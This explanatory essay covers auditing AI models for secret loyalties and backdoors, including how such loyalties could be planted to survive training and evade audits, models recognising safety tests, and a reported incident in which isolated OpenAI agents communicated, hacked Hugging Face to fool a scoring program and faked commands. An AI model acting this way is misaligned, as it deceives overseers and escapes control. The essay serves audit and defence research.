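Automation could make employees less of an obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about political power. Anyone trying to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems did that work, the leader would need far fewer people. He might openly order the systems to obey only him, keep the most powerful ones for a small group, or secretly make them loyal to him.

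### What a secret loyalty would require

A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* takes this definition from Kwon and colleagues. If xAI's explanation is true, Grok 4's searches don't qualify, because nobody intended them.

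Loyalties differ in how often they become active and how much freedom the model has to choose what to do. A narrow loyalty has a fixed trigger and a fixed action. For example, the bank's assistant might recommend the budgeting app whenever a customer mentions rent. A model with a broad loyalty would look for a chance to help its principal in every task. It might soften a report about him for one customer and leave a weakness in software it writes for another.

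*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as possible culprits. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) is most worried about states and the leaders of AI companies. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training systems, can bypass security rules, and will probably be among the last people AI replaces.

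A culprit also has to choose when to act. Before a model's main training, even an outsider can plant text on public websites and hope that the developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. But later training may gradually remove the behaviour. An insider who tampers with the final stage of training runs less of that risk but needs more access.

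In Banerjee's example of a year-long training run, someone who inserts a loyalty in the ninth month has to make it survive three more months of legitimate training. That could mean teaching the model to resist correction, for instance by pretending to have changed. Inserting the loyalty at the end would avoid the problem, but developers keep retraining their models after release, so training may have no reliable end. An executive who sets the release schedule would know better than most when to act.

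Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why a broad loyalty is harder to build than a narrow one. For a narrow loyalty, the attacker decides the trigger and the response, and the model only has to learn the link between them. A broadly loyal model has to know who the principal is and what he wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of getting caught and choose a useful action. Teaching all this probably takes many more examples, and reviewers are more likely to notice examples about one person's interests and how to avoid detection.

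That last advantage may not be dependable. In an experiment Kwon describes, researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions and removed every overt reference to the country. Other models trained on those answers still became pro-British. Having a reviewer paraphrase every example didn't prevent this, nor did using a judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked. But naming the UK as a favourite country falls far short of scheming on Britain's behalf.

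An attacker's training, like a developer's, can have unintended effects. Banerjee imagines someone training a model to nudge users towards North Korea's point of view and getting one that openly supports dictatorships or misbehaves in general, as models did after training on insecure code. He doubts that this will stop attackers, because planted loyalties in two sets of experiments behaved as intended. Those experiments involved narrow loyalties or simple preferences, though, so they are weak evidence about broad loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which reports one of the two sets, mainly found that black-box audits can miss a narrow loyalty.

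### When the suspect runs the company

Defenders have real advantages. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* points out that an attacker has to get into the training process, which the defenders control. They can restrict access, require several people to approve each change, and keep logs of data, code and weights. Unlike an accidental fault, an attacker leaves traces in those logs and may fear punishment.

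Defenders also know roughly whom to suspect. Banerjee estimates about 25 principals worth checking first, plus 500 to 2,000 insiders. Testers can check whether a model treats one of them differently from similar people, which is easier than searching for any possible hidden goal. Kwon cautions that each check takes a lot of work, because favouritism may appear only across many situations. Detection is harder still if the loyalty stays dormant until the model receives a password.

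Most of these defences assume that the company's leaders are honest. If the chief executive is the suspect, the people who keep the logs work for him. He can approve an exception to the access rules, explain an odd training run as confidential research or have the records deleted. Banerjee suggests monitoring what staff ask the company's AI researchers to do, but someone has to read those conversations and be free to act on them. He also argues that defenders need to catch each culprit only once, because the company can then dismiss him and lock him out. The company is unlikely to do this if the culprit is the chief executive, because he runs it.

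Some protections against a corrupt executive don't depend on him. Requiring several people's approval still helps if any of them would refuse and report the request, particularly if they can't easily lose their jobs for it. Prosecutors can punish him even if his company won't. Outsiders can test whether the model favours him when he is named. A customer can also give the same task to models from several companies and investigate where they disagree, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. Banerjee thinks this comparison may stop working, because he expects one company to get so far ahead that no rival's model could check its model's work.

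Finding that a model is loyal to the chief executive wouldn't prove that he put the loyalty there. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* notes that models may pick up loyalty to their makers by accident, partly because such loyalty is common in people and in fiction. A bias towards a person is also less suspicious the more often he appears in the training data, and Musk appears in it a great deal. xAI's quick change to Grok 4's prompt doesn't settle the question, since embarrassment could also explain it. xAI holds the training data and reward settings, which would be much better evidence.

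## What access auditors need to check a developer's account

Suppose the bank's regulator asks the developer whether its model favours the developer's own budgeting app. The developer replies that the model treats all apps alike, that nobody trained it to do otherwise, and that internal tests found no bias. An auditor can learn a good deal about how the model treats apps by asking it questions, but its answers won't show her what the training rewarded or what the internal tests found.

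### Four levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can do only what any customer can. She might ask the bank's assistant for money-saving advice in thousands of different ways and count how often it recommends the app.

A developer can give auditors extra access without handing over the weights. It can switch off the filters, show them the model's hidden reasoning and report the probability of each possible next token. It can also let them control the exact text that reaches the model, so they can write the first words of an answer and have the model continue.

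Access to the model's output probabilities can save auditors a lot of work. If the assistant has a 0.2% chance of naming the developer's app at the point where it names a product, an auditor would have to repeat the question about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the app at least once. With the probabilities, she could read the 0.2% directly.

With white-box access, the auditor can look for patterns of internal activity connected with the app, calculate which inputs would make the model most likely to recommend it, or retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns.

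The developer can also open its records to auditors and let them question its staff. The records include training data, reward settings, change logs and internal test results.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The assistant rarely recommends the app in answer to questions like those tested | The assistant never recommends the app | Whether the model or a filter produced the result, and why |
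| Safeguards off, fuller outputs | The model refuses to help with card fraud even without its filter | The model is safe without its filter | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |
| White-box | Retraining and internal searches recovered nothing about a customer's debts | The model has forgotten her debts, if brief retraining on unrelated text brings them back | Who wanted the behaviour |
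| Records and staff | A fault came from a reward that its designers expected to be harmless | The developer learned of the fault only after release | Whether the records are complete, and how the model behaves now |

### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, pointed out that outside audits of leading models had mostly used black-box access, as far as the public knew. They argue that this is too little for four main reasons:

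- A model can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and backdoors and unusual jailbreaks easily escape them.
- Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they can't tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one with a good filter.
- A developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it and leave the underlying flaw in place.
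- When auditors ask a language model to explain a decision, its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

White-box access helps most with the problem that there are too many possible inputs to test. An auditor who has the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would change the output. She can then search for harmful inputs systematically, by repeatedly making small changes that bring the output closer to a harmful one. This works less well for text than for images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but researchers have partial solutions. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones.

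Casper and colleagues also think that internal evidence could support a claim that no number of test questions can prove. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. The logic is sound, but auditors would probably rarely find this, since a capable model is likely to represent a political view that a user has just stated.

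*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests should be the minimum for any audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system and carry fewer risks than deeper access. An auditor who examined the developer's weights without the bank's prompt, tools and filters would be studying something that no customer of the bank uses. Casper and colleagues don't deny that black-box tests are useful, but they argue that the tests leave too much unchecked.

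### Security, secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving auditors access. If an auditor copied the weights or had a laptop containing them stolen, the weights could leak, and the leak could not be undone. Training records contain methods that competitors would like to know. Audits also take up engineers' time and use expensive computers.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can run white-box experiments without receiving the weights. The developer would keep the model on its own servers and give auditors an interface for submitting experiments. The interface would need careful design, because some outputs that seem harmless, such as weights multiplied by the activity passing through them, might let someone reconstruct the model. The developer would therefore need a way to object to a request, and someone else would have to settle the dispute. Alternatively,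 auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one.

Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices, under confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. This costs more, but other industries accept the expense. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

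Some companies have argued that auditors don't need deeper access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because weights are very hard to read, but auditors want them mainly to run experiments.

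### Searching for behaviours that researchers have planted

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to judge because nobody knows what a perfect audit would have found. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then looked for the objective with different kinds of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label, could recover the objective.

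Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the weights. The auditor formats the text so that the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to conceal information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

An experiment with four teams and one model can show that an audit can succeed, but it gives little evidence of how often audits would succeed. *AuditBench* provides many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each one in two ways, by training the model on conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other,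 to train the models not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
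| None | The agent writes system prompts and messages | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper | The model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The model continues an answer that has already been started | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Another auditing program supplies conversations it has already run | 30.9% |
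| Honesty steering | The tool strengthens internal activity associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied inputs for the tool. Without the helper, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent didn't use them well. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because they don't need access to the weights. However, a customer typing into a chat window cannot remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. An auditor using these tools on a hosted model might therefore need more access than the developer gives the public.

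White-box tools did worse overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. In some cases they helped much more. With chat alone, the agent identified one of these models' opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words, but in 15 by prefilling with a helper.

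The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour would presumably train a model this way.

These results don't show that auditors can do without the weights. The agent sometimes failed to follow a relevant clue from a sparse autoencoder, and an experienced person might have done better. The scoring also ignored up to nine wrong guesses, each of which could be a false accusation in a real audit. Behaviours planted by narrow training may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training.

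Black-box access was less effective in other experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which such access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### How much the auditor needs to know beforehand

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty has a harder task, because the model may behave normally until the interests of the person it is loyal to are at stake. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers tried to measure this difficulty by training Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be loyal to one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise, they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

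The training worked about equally well for models of every size. The models encouraged the user in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 1% of those where the user's views favoured a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models as if they had different amounts of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can also have secret loyalties.
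3. As in 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty.
4. As in 2, plus the politician's name.
5. Everything above.

They tried five black-box techniques, with 30 answers for each technique, model and level. At the first three levels, they detected nothing. Even an auditor who knew which kind of user to imitate failed if she didn't know whom the model served. Once the auditor knew the name, the detection rates were as follows:

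| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Write the start of the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write the start of the model's private reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Have the model continue raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Have the model write both sides of the conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |

A score of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so the differences between techniques are weak evidence that some work better than others. Some of the failures may also have occurred more because the loyalty was weak than because it was well hidden, since the behaviour appeared less reliably outside the researchers' own test conversations.

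At the fifth level, the Petri auditing program drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it had any loyalty training. An auditor who tested only the suspected politician could easily have concluded that a model had loyalty training when it had none. Comparing him with others helped in a separate test of the 7-billion-weight model, where the five techniques produced loyal answers 18% of the time for him and 4% to 8% of the time for four alternatives.

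In principle, an auditor could repeat this comparison for every plausible beneficiary and condition. Banerjee would check 25 principals first. If she tested each under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, she would need 20,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be among the 40.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and trained three more models with 7 billion weights. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning they were, from 1 to 5.

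| Share of data poisoned | Loyal behaviour when conditions were right | Best detection rate by an auditor who knew the name | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

One flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, so an auditor with the data would probably have caught all three attacks. But these examples were conspicuous because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A conversation that steered a customer towards a £6 budgeting app would look like ordinary advice. Small samples are also likely to miss poisoned documents when they are rare. If 250 were scattered among 10 million documents, a random sample of 100 would include one only about once in 400 attempts, so someone would have to screen the whole dataset.

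*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes in its abstract that data monitoring and white-box audits are probably both needed in addition to black-box tests. The paper has direct evidence for data monitoring but not for white-box audits, which the researchers didn't try.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even complete access to a finished model may not be enough to check a developer's account of it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, reverses the decision. It could then sell those digits to rejected applicants.

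Write h for an honestly trained model and h̃ for the one with the backdoor, and let their outputs be +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. For an application x, whoever holds a secret key can quickly find a very similar application x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same results for both kinds of model:

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| ≈ 0

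A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition allows slower tests to succeed, but they could take longer than anyone can wait.

One of the two kinds of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues construct uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can be added to any model, and it makes the model reverse its decision when the input contains a valid signature. An auditor with black-box access could not feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This guarantee doesn't extend to an auditor who can examine the model's workings.

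The other kind of backdoor is hard to detect even with white-box access, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for only two simple training methods, random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer. Both methods start from random numbers. The company trains on the correct data with the correct procedure but chooses starting numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Even an auditor who sees the weights, the training data and those starting numbers would have to solve a mathematical problem to detect the pattern, and researchers believe no efficient method can solve it.

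Under those assumptions, the proofs rule out a test that can take any finished classifier and certify that it has no backdoor. They would fail if someone found an efficient way to solve those problems. They concern classifiers, not the large language models behind chatbots, and they don't imply that ordinary planted behaviours are hard to find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker cannot prevent one common kind of backdoor from being reconstructed. In this kind, the attacker teaches the model its trigger only through examples labelled "trigger" or "not trigger". A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and recover a working version of the rule the model learned. Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and was impossible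 to reconstruct.

This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an incident. An auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples. The result also doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as a corrupt executive might arrange.

Access to the training process could give auditors evidence that is missing from the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or several parties could generate them together, and the company could then prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. These proofs require a lot of computation, and the parties have to arrange them before training starts.

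### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural audits rely on the assumption that a model acts the same way when nobody is testing it, which became harder to defend in 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) attributes this finding to Neo Research, whose tests included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

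A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also look for signs in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate at about 29% by this white-box measure. An auditor who could read only the model's answers could not make this measurement.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic checked this on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising tests. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse with real users than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation. The model may ask "is this a test?" as part of spotting a suspicious request, in which case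 it would do the same in ordinary use. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic found "concerning hints" of test awareness with only modest effects on behaviour.

Other research is mixed too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies. In one, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In the other, researchers trained a model to act differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. An auditor would need white-box access to make that adjustment.

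According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

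Records of real use can help auditors because they show how a model behaved with customers outside tests. An auditor could compare what a bank's assistant told customers in March with what it tells her now, if the bank's privacy duties allow it.

### What METR received from OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually clear about what they could and couldn't see.

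They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI gave them:

- about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board;
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their unedited reasoning;
- conversations with nine of its researchers;
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the data. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

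With these records, they could reconstruct what happened in detail. Black-box access would have revealed almost none of it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so they could fool it.

The investigators could also check some of the records against each other. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. To hide an agent's part in the attack, a company would have had to remove it consistently from both sets of records.

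The investigators relied on OpenAI for other points. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the software system the agents had misused. This was consistent with what the investigators understood, but they did not check it carefully.

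What auditors find can depend heavily on who selects the records. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report as they received more data. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have published a much thinner account.

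The agents had falsified some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but more convincing ones would have been harder to notice.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. The model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own accounts of events. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk calling the AI analysis "very credulous". The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. An auditor in the same position would benefit from having another company's model repeat part of the analysis.

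OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread or whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It cut some details of how the main model had been trained and used, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

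OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators didn't see the report before it came out, and checking its claims wasn't part of their remit, so their contribution doesn't mean they endorsed OpenAI's account.

The largest gap in the investigation was the cause of the agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. But the investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning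 during the attack, but they couldn't test whether the same model still cheated when the task was possible.

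## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Suppose an auditor tests the bank's assistant in March and finds that it treats the developer's £6 budgeting app like any other. In June the developer loads new weights onto its servers under the same model name. The auditor's report still describes the March model accurately, but the regulator can't tell whether it applies to the model customers now use.

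The same problem arises when the developer changes something other than the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists system prompts, filters, search tools, settings, server software and hardware among the things that can change while a model's name stays the same, usually for routine reasons such as maintenance. Security warnings about ordinary software name the exact versions affected, so anyone can check whether they have one. By contrast, it remains unclear which version of Grok produced sexualised images of minors, and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

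The bank may not notice a change, because a model's answers already vary between requests. If the share of correct refund answers fell from 99% to 97%, the bank would need to ask nearly 800 test questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### Silent changes

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. This was partly because the June version was less inclined to work through a problem step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 improved at the task over the same period.

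Developers commonly offer version pinning through dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", while plain "gpt-4o" may move to a newer version. Ristea and Mavroudis tested how much a dated name holds constant. They used the "system fingerprint", a label that OpenAI's older interface returns with each answer and that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 labels. The most stable name, a snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one appeared with only 18.8% of its answers. A dated GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163 different labels.

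These results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights, since different hardware or server software could also change the label, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the label means. A customer therefore can't use the label to tell a harmless change of server from a new model. OpenAI has since deprecated the label and left it out of its newer interface.

Companies that host other developers' models also have a financial reason to substitute cheaper ones. The table lists five main ways an outsider can check for substitutions and unannounced updates, roughly from weakest to strongest.

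| Check | What a pass shows | Cost now | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe questions | The service answers a few known questions as expected | Cents | The host, not to treat those questions specially |
| Statistical comparison | Its answers to the sampled prompts are hard to tell from the reference | Often under $1 | The host, as above, and whoever supplied the reference |
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Minutes of computing | Whoever runs the servers, to load that file |
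| Hardware attestation | A chip loaded particular software and weights | A few per cent of capacity in one test, plus setting it up | The chip maker, and whoever checked the software |
| Mathematical proof | The committed weights produced the answer, within stated limits | Roughly 70 to 10,000 times the ordinary computation for a full proof | Whoever wrote and checked the proof software |

### Probe questions

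Even a trivial question can help to identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models differ in which numbers they give most often, so an auditor can ask many times and compare the counts, paying for one token per answer.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used a more elaborate set of probes, LLMmap, to test "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. These services had been used in 187 research papers. The team tested 24 endpoints, each a single model offered by one of three services. For 11 of them, the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised. The answers from "GPT-5" on two of the services, for example, best matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

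In a trial with known models, the probes wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the model was the one claimed and missed 5% of substitutions. But a service can pass the probes and still behave very differently from the official one. Two of the services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

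A dishonest host can also learn to recognise the probes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the host could send those probes to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Asking a model what it is works even less well, because the host can write "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt.

### Comparing answers with a reference

An auditor can make the probes harder to recognise by using ordinary prompts and comparing whole answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, then estimate how far apart the two sources are:

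MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. x and x′ are two separate answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, k measures how similar a pair of answers is, and E is the average over many pairs. If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the three terms cancel.

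Suppose the auditor asks whether a customer can get an overdraft fee refunded and looks only at the first word of each answer. The trusted copy says "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20%, while the service says "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. Let k be 1 if two first words match and 0 if they don't.

- Two answers from the trusted copy: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
- Two answers from the service: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
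- One answer from each: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

So MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. With a limited number of answers, even two identical models would rarely score exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know what scores chance alone would produce. She can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate, perhaps 1,000 times. If hardly any of these random splits score as high as the original grouping, the sources probably differ.

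For full answers, Gao and colleagues define k as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compression or watermarking 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose that one of them co-founded Together AI, and say the company learned of the research only on publication.

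Failing the test doesn't prove dishonesty, since the host may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software. Cai and colleagues found that even copies of the same model on reputable services could score far apart. They also found that a host could evade the test by using a substitute for only some requests. The test did no better than chance when a compressed version answered 20% of requests.

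*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect occasional substitution of another model without mistaking honest differences in settings for it. The method looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. Occasional substitution leaves a few such answers, whereas an honest difference in settings tends to shift all the answers a little. The paper reports that the method detects low rates of substitution without many false alarms, both on real services and on mixtures its developers made.

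With a closed model, the customer has no trusted copy and can compare the service only with the developer's own service or with its own past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to compare a service with its past. The test sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, but their averages shift when the model changes. In trials on open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

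The team checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among the 14 run by Fireworks and two among Azure's four. The method can't tell new weights from new server software. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return. A host that wants to hide a change can stop returning them. It could also train the new version to give the old answers to the prompts it expects, and Ristea and Mavroudis say no prompt-based test can catch a host that has done this successfully.

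### A fingerprint of the file

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. If one weight changes, the string changes too, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. A computer hashing a gigabyte a second would need under three minutes for the 140-gigabyte file of a model with 70 billion weights. The developer can publish the string without revealing the weights.

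Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, which is useful to a customer that runs its own servers. A bank with a model on a closed network could hash the file its auditor tested and check each morning that its servers still load the same file. When the developer hosts the model, it could publish the correct hash of the audited file but run a different one.

A hash also doesn't show how much a change matters. Rounding the weights to save memory produces a completely different hash, even if customers would hardly notice the change. Rewriting the system prompt doesn't affect the hash of the weights at all, so to check the whole assistant, the bank would also need hashes of the prompt, filters and settings.

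### Hardware that reports what it is running

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The chip hashes the software and weights as they load, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The bank can compare this hash with that of the audited model without seeing the weights.

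Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion weights running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and users waited 16% longer for the first token. The result may not apply to the largest models, which run across many chips. Ristea and Mavroudis think the main obstacle is the engineering, including a key-management system, which doesn't yet exist for AI services.

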